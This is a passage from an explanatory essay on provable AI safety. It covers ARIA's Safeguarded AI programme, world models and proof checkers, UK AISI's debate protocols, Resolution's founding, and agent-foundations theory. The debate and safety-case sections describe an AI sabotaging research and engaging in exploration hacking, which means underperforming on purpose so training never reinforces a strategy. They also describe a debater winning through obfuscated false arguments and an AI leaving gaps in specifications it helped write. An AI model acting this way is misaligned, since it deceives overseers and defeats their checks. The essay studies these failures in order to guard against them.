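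The number doesn't reflect the size of a failure. A day when one house loses power counts the same as a day when the whole country does, so a grid operator would need stricter limits for larger failures. The comparison also has to be with something sensible, such as the operator's existing schedule. If "nothing" meant leaving the grid uncontrolled, the grid would soon black out, so everyone would lose power anyway and the AI could never count as harming anyone.

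One way to prove a limit of this kind uses a certificate called a supermartingale. Take the simpler claim that the chance of anyone losing power is at most 10⁻⁴. A certificate for it is a function B that gives every state of the grid a number of zero or more, such that:

1. B is at most 1 in every permitted starting state;
2. B is at least 10,000 in every state where someone has lost power;
3. from any state, the average value of B after the controller's next decision is no higher than it is now.

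If all three conditions hold in the world model, the chance of ever reaching a blackout is at most 1/10,000. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1, never borrows and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1/10,000 chance of ever holding £10,000. Finding a suitable B may be very hard, but checking the conditions is usually much easier, so an AI could search for one without anyone having to trust the AI.

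Now suppose the world model omits a cause of failure. Two power lines supply a city, and each has failed on about one day in 1,000. In the model, the failures are independent, so the chance of losing both lines is about one in a million a day. The operator's existing schedule keeps enough local power stations running to supply the city if both lines fail. The AI saves money by shutting those stations down and relying on at least one line working. The proof that this keeps the risk within the limit is valid for the model. But both lines cross the same hill, and nearly every failure happens when ice brings down both. The true chance that the AI causes a blackout is therefore about one in 1,000 a day, which is ten times the limit and adds up to about 31% over a year.

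This system would not meet Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, because the world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and this one does not. The verifier checks only against the model, so it cannot detect the omission, and someone has to notice it by other means.

### Why testing might not be enough

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, which have to pass rigorous safety certification. They conclude that developers of sufficiently capable or risky AI systems should have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in their safety. They also mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

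They argue that testing cannot supply this evidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Like ARC, Dalrymple and colleagues worry that later use may not resemble the tests. They add that powerful AI will itself create new situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change.

Harm also depends on what happens after the AI produces an output. A command to shut down a power station may be harmless on one day and cause a blackout on another. Proving anything about outcomes therefore requires a world model, an explicit account of how outputs lead to outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead extract an understandable policy from the network and prove things about that. But they expect the world model to be simpler than the policy in many cases, just as the rules of chess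 are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

The last premise is that people can build all three components soon enough and at a cost developers will accept. Most objections to Guaranteed Safe AI concern whether anyone can build the components.

### Accuracy of world models

The world may be too complicated or chaotic to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that a proof shows that the controller never causes harm over n steps in the model. The controller is then safe in reality with probability at least

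(1 − ε)ⁿ

For the grid, n is 48 half hours a day. To keep the daily risk below 10⁻⁴, ε has to be below about one in 480,000, so the model may be wrong no more than about once in 27 years. This figure is cautious, because not every error would cause a blackout. If the only evidence for this bound on ε were a record of correct predictions, 95% confidence would require about 82 years of error-free half-hourly predictions, on a grid that stayed the same throughout.

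A better option is for the model to allow any degree of connection between the failures of the two power lines, so that the verifier has to check the worst case. The controller could then pass only by keeping some local power stations running. This costs money, but the limit would still hold in the ice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, since nobody can predict their behaviour in detail. The model lists a range of things that a person might do, and the proof has to cover them all. However, the method only helps with uncertainties that somebody has thought to include.

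Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would be impossible in a world too chaotic to model. This gives some reason to think accurate models can exist. But a dangerous AI might have such a model in a form people cannot read, as the predictor in ARC's vault did. The AI would also have to predict only the results of its own plan, while a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong.

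Their final reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it helps a regulator who wants to challenge the assumptions, but it doesn't make them more accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system while it runs and hand control to a simpler backup if observations contradict the model. On the grid, the backup might restart the local power stations when the first line fails, if there is still time.

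Bengio is pursuing a related form of the criterion at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025. It is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a non-agentic system, meaning one that explains data and answers questions but has no goals of its own. Many theories can fit the same data, so the system is meant to weigh them by P(T | D), the probability of a theory T given the data D. A theory in which ice brings down both power lines would get some weight even if another theory fitted the records slightly better. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. This estimate is also computed from world models, but it gives a weaker assurance than a proved limit. Dalrymple and colleagues expect neural networks trained to estimate P(T | D) to approach the right answer with more computing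 power, but this does not show how close a particular network has come.

### Specifying harm

A grid operator can define a blackout, but harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to define. The effects of advice depend on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure may match human judgement in normal conditions but stop matching it once a powerful AI optimises for that measure.

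As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues define an action as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and a different action would have led to a better one. Applied to the grid, this definition can give a different result from the example specification. If demand rises suddenly, the existing schedule would lead to a blackout, and the AI fails to prevent it by starting an available reserve station, then the AI has caused harm under this definition, provided the default is that people have power. Under the specification it has not, because the same people would have lost power without the AI. A proof that the AI satisfies one standard would therefore provide little evidence that it satisfies the other. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that putting such a definition into a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

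Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general objection about specifications by arguing that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, and that better AI will help people write specifications and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. ARC can postpone this problem, but Safeguarded AI can't, because its verifier needs a specification to check against. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that many useful specifications are narrow. For example, people could try to prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, or that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.

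### The cost of proof

Formal proofs about software have taken a great deal of labor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, cites two examples. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. The proof for CompCert, a program that translates source code into machine code, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines. Verifying an AI controller in a physical environment is harder still.

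Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of this work. A proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code that people write and understand, and it will reject a faulty proof whether a person or an AI wrote it. They also think an AI trained only on mathematics and computer science, and allowed only to add to a library of proofs, would have little opportunity to seek power. Much of the work would only need to be done once, because later AI systems could reuse the specifications and methods.

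This reply looks stronger than it did in 2024. ARIA cites a test with 12,504 formal specifications, in which language models produced programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification. The rate was 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use. But the models were given the specifications, so the test didn't measure how well AI can write a specification or model a physical system.

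### The original plan for gatekeepers

Dalrymple, who often goes by "davidad", first published his plan for the ARIA programme in February 2024. In it Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an arrangement of AI systems and people that would let an autonomous AI operate only within proven limits. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers adapt copies of an existing frontier model, with abilities limited to roughly human level, to help experts write the world model and the specification.
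2. People audit every change, and groups of stakeholders discuss which risks are acceptable.
3. Developers train another copy, which could be far more capable than any human, to do the task in a way that is easy to verify.
4. An AI searches for a proof that the trained system stays within the limit on harm.
5. A separate proof checker examines the result, and people deploy the system only if it passes.

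Dalrymple organised the work around three objections he expected from sceptics: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that a system with a safety proof could not compete economically, and that nobody would use it even if it could. He hoped to answer them with a modelling language that experts without mathematical training could use, a verified controller that outperformed ordinary ones in simulation, and an organisation that used such a system. The programme was to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use might be worth billions of pounds.

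His larger aim was for governments and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. They might do so if scientists came to see this approach as practical. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple argued that such an agreement could be stable under certain conditions. The approach would have to produce, within 15 years, systems that could defend humanity against dangerous AI built by others, and in the meantime deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

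This competitiveness requirement for the whole arrangement is far weaker than ARC's. Dalrymple was willing to give up most of the value of advanced AI for a time, provided everyone important did so together.

### The change of course

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit for the machine-learning part of the programme. It paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, then cancelled the competition in late 2025, shortly before applications closed.

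In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He therefore thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to create. He had already concluded that he would probably choose none of the applicants. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they should not stop at once, he agreed.

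ARIA moved the money to the mathematical toolkit and widened its intended uses beyond physical control systems to software, hardware and other areas. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid, water systems or air traffic control. He also expected AI companies to use the toolkit in training, where a model that has to produce a valid proof cannot earn its reward with a program that passes a few tests but fails elsewhere. The toolkit could therefore make frontier models more capable, which Dalrymple thought would make it more valuable.

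ARIA then also dropped the second phase of its applications in physical systems. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". The failure of that hypothesis damaged the original plan more than the loss of the machine-learning phase did, because a gatekeeper cannot control much if people can get the same powerful model without it.

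Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann replaced him as director. Ammann had co-written the 2024 paper and helped run the programme from before its launch. According to ARIA, existing contracts for the toolkit did not change.

### Proofs about what AI makes

In May 2026, Ammann published a new thesis for the programme in *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that the programme changed because AI had progressed faster than expected and an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI by making important systems harder to attack and more reliable.

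In 2024 the example specification limited the harm that an AI controller could cause. In 2026 Ammann mostly wants proofs about the things AI produces, including software, chip designs, cryptographic components and scientific models. AI agents can write software much faster than people can check it, and she wants tools that let the agents write the proofs too. She still wants proofs for power grid control systems, some of which would contain neural networks, so the earlier demand for proofs about AI controllers remains. But the programme no longer depends on having a proof for every powerful AI.

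Even an untrustworthy AI can usefully write proofs about software. If a firewall comes with a valid proof that it blocks all unauthorised traffic, the proof holds whatever the AI intended. But if the AI also helped to write the specification, it could leave a gap in the definition of "unauthorised", and the proof checker would still accept the result. Ammann recognises that people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme studies how people can inspect these when AI produces far more material than anyone can read.

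A proof about the firewall also does not limit what else the AI does. Ammann's open questions include how much the programme can gain from AI that may not be aligned or reliable, and whether to assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". In the original plan, the proof was supposed to provide safety even if the AI was badly misaligned. The new plan will work much better if somebody else keeps AI agents under control. Proofs about how training shapes an AI would address that problem more directly, but they are not the programme's main focus.

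### Cybersecurity as the first application

AI is making cyberattacks easier. ARIA reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. There is good evidence that proofs can help. In HACMS, an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems with formally verified software withstood determined attacks, including attacks on a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

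Cybersecurity also makes the world model easier to write. ARIA limits its claim to attacks that work by sending data to code running on hardware. A computer behaves much more regularly than a city or its weather, and ARIA argues that people can in principle describe its behaviour completely. The limit excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and attacks that exploit a machine's physical properties. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. The models are still incomplete. Manufacturers usually describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and two processors built from the same document may behave differently.

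ARIA has set aside £20 million for this work. It plans to fund three to six "blue teams", with roughly £2.5–3.5 million each, to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and one independent "red team" to attack it. The teams work in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, the blue teams build a system and prove that it meets a stated specification, given certain assumptions about the attacker.
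2. For one week, the red team tries to break it.
3. In the last week, the blue teams study the results and choose a harder target.

ARIA says it needs the red team because the specification may be incomplete, the assumptions may leave out real attacks, and the hardware or software beneath the proof may fail. The grid example has the same weaknesses. Dalrymple and colleagues had argued in 2024 that testers' attacks cannot establish safety, and the new programme uses them to look for mistakes that a proof cannot reveal. A successful attack on a verified system would be especially informative, because it would have to exploit something the specification or the assumptions left out.

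### What funded teams have produced

The first grants went to mathematicians and computer scientists working on the modelling languages. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work by Pawel Sobocinski at Tallinn University of Technology on languages for specifications and models. Nicola Gambino at the University of Manchester is looking for a single mathematical account of what such languages mean. Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard at the University of Kent study ways to analyse programs that involve probability.

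ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* earlier described the intended output of the theory work as one "dissertation-length definition" of the languages. In May 2026 Ammann still described this definition as something the programme aims to deliver. She compared the ambition to the relational model, the 1970 theory on which most databases rest. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time to build widely used software on the unfinished definition.

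SAILS, which studies the supply of medicines, is the project ARIA describes most fully. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. It then built a library and mathematical models of how those chains work, and identified the most promising uses for verified AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test tools. This is useful groundwork for a world model, but ARIA does not report that the project has produced a verified limit on harm or a controller that a company has put into use.

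The cybersecurity work has produced even less so far because it is so new. ARIA planned to start the first teams in September 2026, and in the autumn it still planned to announce the successful applicants in the coming months, according to its funding page, also called *Safeguarded AI*.

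## Guarantees in the limit: from the UK AI Security Institute to Resolution

ARIA's programme now leaves keeping AI agents under control mostly to others. Another British public body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), took up this work. UK AISI tests advanced AI models and advises policymakers, and in May 2025 its alignment team published an agenda for training AI systems to be honest. The team wanted to prove that its training methods would work, given enough resources.

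An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training or oversight process gives the desired result, such as honest answers, in the limit of enough data, computing power and model capacity. To rely on such a proof, researchers also have to show by other means that a real training run comes close enough to the limit. UK AISI chose this approach because tests on current models may provide too little evidence about much more capable ones, and full formal verification may be too hard.

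This criterion is weaker than ARC's worst-case criterion. Learning theory usually gives a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small failure rate, but ARC's breaker needs only one plausible failure to win. If ε is one in 1,000, an AI that takes a million actions gets about 1,000 of them wrong. Those mistakes may do little harm if they occur at random, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced AI might control where they occur. The breaker could also describe a training run that never gets near the limit.

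The criterion is still stronger than a good test result, which covers one model and the questions testers tried. A theorem can cover every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has built yet, and it gives a reason to expect honesty.

### Debate between AI systems

The team's main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer, a person judges, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Irving later became UK AISI's chief scientist.

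*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a piece of software. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses a library, a collection of ready-made code. They end up disagreeing over which version of the library is in use, and the judge can check that without reading the rest of the code.

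The theory comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems need. Suppose an answer rests on a calculation of about a million steps. One debater states the result, and the other says which half of the calculation contains a mistake. They keep halving the disputed part, and after 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that, with an extra rule for cross-examination, a judge limited to polynomial time could settle any problem in the class NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are so long that checking one takes exponential time. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always know where the mistake is.

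### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters may not know where the error in an argument is. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, discovered this by running experiments in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules, then got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a complicated false argument in which neither side could locate the error. The honest debater could say that something was wrong somewhere, but the dishonest one would reply that an opponent who knew of an error should be able to point to it.

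Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. One example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The liar claims it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into 12 ranges, and claims none contains a factor. Both debaters know this is false, but neither can say which range contains a factor. If a debate has one hidden flaw and runs for five rounds with 12 subclaims each, an honest debater who guesses would find the flaw about once in 250,000 debates.

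In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument. The software AI would have to explain every piece of its code in advance, so debate would lose much of its efficiency.

### The prover–estimator protocol

Their next proposal gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

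1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, then breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and he loses. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
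4. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat the last two steps for it.
5. In the last round, the human judge decides the remaining claim, and Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she predicted.

Bob no longer has to find a hidden flaw. Suppose one of 12 subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 1 in 12 chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, but she earns very little because his estimate is off by only 1/12, and by at most 1/144 if she hides the flaw again in the next round.

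An honest Alice does better. If Bob's first estimate is wrong, he must eventually contradict either himself or the judge. The rewards grow each round, so Alice's gain when he does outweighs any earlier losses.

Let d be the number of times Alice can break a claim down, and let ρ measure how sensitive her argument is to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim has, on nearly all questions, an expected payoff of at least

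1/ρ^(d+1)

however much computing power Bob has. They also prove that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who can hold her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η gets smaller as Bob gets more computing power. If η is negligible, an Alice who is right on 70% of questions earns at most 70% of the amount that honesty would guarantee her. Training that rewards payoff should therefore favour correct answers.

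The sensitivity ρ depends on the kind of argument. Suppose that 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of the 12 do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn her claim. If each study is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong studies among the eight is at most 8ε, so the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 4ε, and ρ is 4. A chain of 12 steps fails if any step is wrong, so its ρ is 12.

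With d = 5, an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of at least 1/4,096 for arguments like the first and about 1/3,000,000 for arguments like the second, although the payoff from the last round alone can be as high as 1. Many mathematical proofs are chains of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use a proof checker for mathematical subclaims and reserve debate for less exact evidence.

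If Alice has no stable way to argue for a true claim, Bob can win and the protocol rejects the claim. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The correctness guarantee is more demanding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if training reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which Alice plays nearly as well as possible against a Bob who adapts to her, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 5, the assumption that Alice knows the answers to her subclaims may fail on no more than about one question in 410,000, and the same limit applies to the assumption that her argument is stable.

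The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so it does not show that the judge reaches the right verdict in any particular debate. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

### What the theorem leaves open

To make a safety case, a developer lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, who were at UK AISI, sketched one to find out what a developer would have to show besides a theorem about debate. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It has perhaps 12 hours to do one or two weeks of human work and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the AI sabotages the research. The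 developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At that equilibrium, the AI makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the AI is in use, because training continues.
4. The AI cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few mistakes.

The theorem supports part of the second claim, but it shows only that suitable debaters exist for the first. A model might engage in exploration hacking, deliberately avoiding a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody knows how to rule this out reliably. They also have only weak evidence that gradient descent could find the equilibrium in a realistic time.

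The second claim also depends on the judge and on the form of the argument. Random errors by human judges should average out over training, but shared biases will not. Some truths may be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will work. A debater might also change a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the trick.

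The fourth claim restricts the whole argument to low-stakes uses. Suppose the AI takes 10,000 actions and gets one in 1,000 wrong. The developer has to assume that the ten or so mistakes are as harmful as possible, then show that sabotage would take many more than ten. This doesn't work if a single action could cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues hope that an AI in a low-stakes setting could help with the research needed for more dangerous settings, but they conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

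Even if this work succeeded completely, it would establish only honesty. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can be honest and follow the rules but still disclose information in the transcript that it should not.

### Singular learning theory

Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data and then behave differently elsewhere. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, helps to predict which of them learning will favour. Timaeus, a research group, applies it to alignment. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain the central result roughly as follows. After n training examples, the most probable solution is the one with the lowest value of

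n × loss + λ × ln n

where loss is the average error and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. A solution has a low λ if many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well.

A simple solution can therefore be more probable than a more accurate one. If the intended solution has a loss lower by 0.001 but a λ higher by 10, then, ignoring smaller terms, the simpler and possibly dangerous solution stays more probable until there are about 117,000 examples. If the two have exactly the same loss, as ARC's two reporters do on questions that people can check, more data increases the simpler one's advantage.

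Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this matters for alignment because most current methods work by changing the training data, which shapes the network's internal structure only indirectly. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* gives a similar reason for interest in the field, which is that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in another situation. But most of the results concern Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent follows a single path and may end at a setting that is improbable under the theory. Experiments on small networks suggest that the theory is still a useful guide, though this is much weaker than a guarantee.

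### From Sequent to Resolution

In June 2026, members of UK AISI's alignment team and of Timaeus founded Resolution, a nonprofit, to pursue both kinds of theory. It was first called Sequent, and Clark (2026) covered its launch under that name in *Import AI 461*. Irving, who told 80,000 Hours that he left the British government for family reasons, leads it. The other founders include Jacob Pfau from UK AISI, and Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet from Timaeus. Murfet had given up a tenured post to work on singular learning theory. Resolution's main office is in Berkeley, and it hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

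The founders write that ideally people would prove an approach to superintelligence safe before building it, but that they will probably have to settle for much less. They aim for "higher confidence", meaning more a priori confidence than the AI companies' experimental programmes are likely to give. They want principled reasons to expect that an AI which behaves well in training and tests will also behave well on long tasks in the world, where people cannot easily control the conditions. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* adds evidence of why alignment is hard as a second acceptable result.

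This criterion is looser than those of MIRI and ARC. Soares and Fallenstein described what a finished solution would have to include, and Christiano described when he would reject a method. Resolution describes what would count as an improvement but does not say how much confidence would be enough.

Irving distrusts the companies' experiments because they all involve systems below the level he worries about. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a model that had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. When the interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better, Irving agreed that they might but did not want to rely on it. He also pointed out that current models can manage only a few turns of debate before their reasoning fails. Experiments with them therefore reveal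 little about debates with hundreds of turns, which mathematicians can study on paper.

Resolution plans a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets because its founders know of no single approach that is very likely to work. Besides debate and learning theory, the areas of interest include:

- heuristic arguments, the subject of ARC's work;
- game theory and agent foundations;
- "personas", the clusters of traits that models pick up from human writing. For example, training a model to write insecure code can also make it praise dictators.

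The founders hope that partial results in one area will fill gaps in another. Learning theory might show when in training an intervention has the most effect, and debate might show which behaviour to reward at that point.

They also rely heavily on AI to do the research. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. But the founders admit that choosing the right definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems lack the judgement of the best researchers. Correcting the debate theorem, for example, required a new definition of stability. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, and cites a paper on the difficulty of automating alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a member of that team is also unsure how much AI will speed up its work.

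### Finite training

A theorem about the limit may be a poor guide to a finite training run. The debate theorem does give a finite bound on how large Bob must be, but the bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For 12 subclaims, that factor alone is about 69 billion. A good Bob might be much smaller in practice, but the proof does not show this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists by describing a procedure that would construct him, but they point out that nobody could run it because every step requires the true answers. A developer would therefore have to find him some other way. They also suggest using Alice's payoff to judge whether training has succeeded. But a high payoff could also mean that Bob is a weak opponent, so the developer would need separate evidence that he is close to the best possible one.

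Resolution concedes much of this. It does not aim to prove guarantees for neural networks, and its founders say that none exist for any learner powerful enough to reach human-level AI. They plan to prove theorems about simplified models, under stated assumptions about training, and then make real training meet those assumptions as closely as possible. They expect to gain some confidence even where the assumptions do not strictly hold. They call their theories "toy", and say that even a formal proof will always leave room for further tests. They also want to use learning theory to work out which equilibria practical training can reach, since a safe equilibrium is useless if training never reaches it.

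Irving argues for studying the limit partly because it can expose bad methods. Some training methods may have no good equilibrium, so the AI ends up behaving badly if training goes on long enough. Others may have both a good and a bad one, and the result depends on the path that training takes. A developer who knew which kind of method they had could drop the first kind and watch the second more closely, even without knowing exactly how long either would take to settle. This is a good reason to do the theory, but it helps more with rejecting methods than with trusting them. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that the methods for supervising superhuman AI would work, and that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution.

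He also thinks success depends on how precisely an AI must be aligned. Rough methods may be enough if an AI that starts out close enough to good behaviour tends to correct itself, but he expects people to fail if alignment requires great precision. The methods that work may also be slower or more expensive than those that do not. He suggests that during a temporary pause developers might accept a method two to ten times slower, though ARC's competitiveness requirement would rule out such a method.

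## Agent foundations groups: what a mathematical theory of agents would have to prove

The debate theorems have a simple target, correct answers to questions. An AI that acts on somebody's behalf has to pursue what that person wants, and nobody has an exact account of what it means for a person or a machine to want something. MIRI tried to supply one in its agent foundations work, which a few small groups have continued.

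Vanessa Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which published new theorems in October 2026. Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, runs Dovetail with Alfred Harwood. In April 2026, Dovetail was recruiting mathematicians for ten-week fellowships (Oxford Mathematical Institute, 2026). ARIA has funded both groups. Resolution also has an agent foundations team, and Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, studies whether an agent can trust its successors.

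### A definition of goals and a bound

Kosoy calls her programme the learning-theoretic agenda, after the branch of computer science that proves how quickly a learner can become good at a task. She explains in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that the theory should eventually let people prove, under well-defined assumptions, that an alignment method works.

Such a proof needs a formal definition that takes an agent, such as the AI's user, and returns that agent's goals. It also needs a limit on how far the AI falls short of them. Let U measure how well things go for the user according to the definition, on a scale from 0 to 1 at each step. Schematically, the theorem would say that over T steps

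(total U under the best policy) − (expected total U under the AI) ≤ B(T)

where B(T) grows more slowly than T. The left-hand side is the AI's regret. If B(T) is √T, the average shortfall is at most 0.01 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million.

An agent's goals are hard to define because the same behaviour can fit different goals. Someone who loses at chess may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation does not settle such cases. Kosoy's candidate method, Physicalist Superimitation, would have the AI work out its user's goals and then pursue them more capably than the user could.

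This criterion requires stronger evidence than ARC's, because it calls for a theorem. It would also give a priori confidence, because the bound would hold for the algorithm before anyone ran it. But, like the debate theorem, it is more lenient about individual failures, because it limits them only on average. Good performance afterwards cannot make up for an irreversible failure, a situation learning theorists call a trap. They often assume that there are no traps, or that the world restarts after each attempt.

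### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a list and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees for such an agent require realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is exactly true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an agent in the physical world cannot meet this requirement. The world is much more complex than the agent, so any set of hypotheses containing an exact description of the world would be far too large for the agent to handle.

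For example, suppose an agent thinks a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.7, and considers the two equally likely. It then sees 5,300 heads in 10,000 tosses. Neither hypothesis fits, but 0.4 fits slightly better, and over so many tosses the small difference adds up to odds of more than 10¹²⁶ to 1 in its favor. The agent becomes practically certain that the chance of heads is 0.4. It bets on tails, expecting to win 60% of the time, but wins 47% if the coin goes on as before. If the chance of heads then rises to 0.7, the agent needs roughly 1,600 more tosses to change its mind, and meanwhile it wins only 30% of its bets.

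The grain of truth problem is to find a natural, general set of strategies that includes the ones best at learning to play against its members. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the problem with two players, Alice and Bob, who are each trying to learn the other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some set H, but a strategy that does well against everything in H may not itself belong to H. If Alice uses a strategy from H, and Bob has to use one outside it to do well against her, then Alice's assumption about Bob is false. The problem is still open despite some progress, and an AI that deals with other AIs of similar ability would face it constantly.

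### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, tries to avoid the need for an exactly true hypothesis. Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* first set it out in 2020 (Diffractor is Appel's pseudonym), and Brittany Gelb has since written a newer introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For each action a, a hypothesis M gives a whole set of probability distributions over what might happen, which in the basic version must be closed and convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members. The agent values the action at

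min over P in M(a) of E_P[reward]

This is the expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set. The agent picks the action with the highest such value.

Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7. It can take a bet that pays 1 on heads, a bet that pays 1 on tails, or a guaranteed 0.45.

| Option | Expected reward if the chance of heads is 0.4 | Expected reward if it is 0.7 | Worst case |
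|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Bet on tails | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Take the certain amount | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

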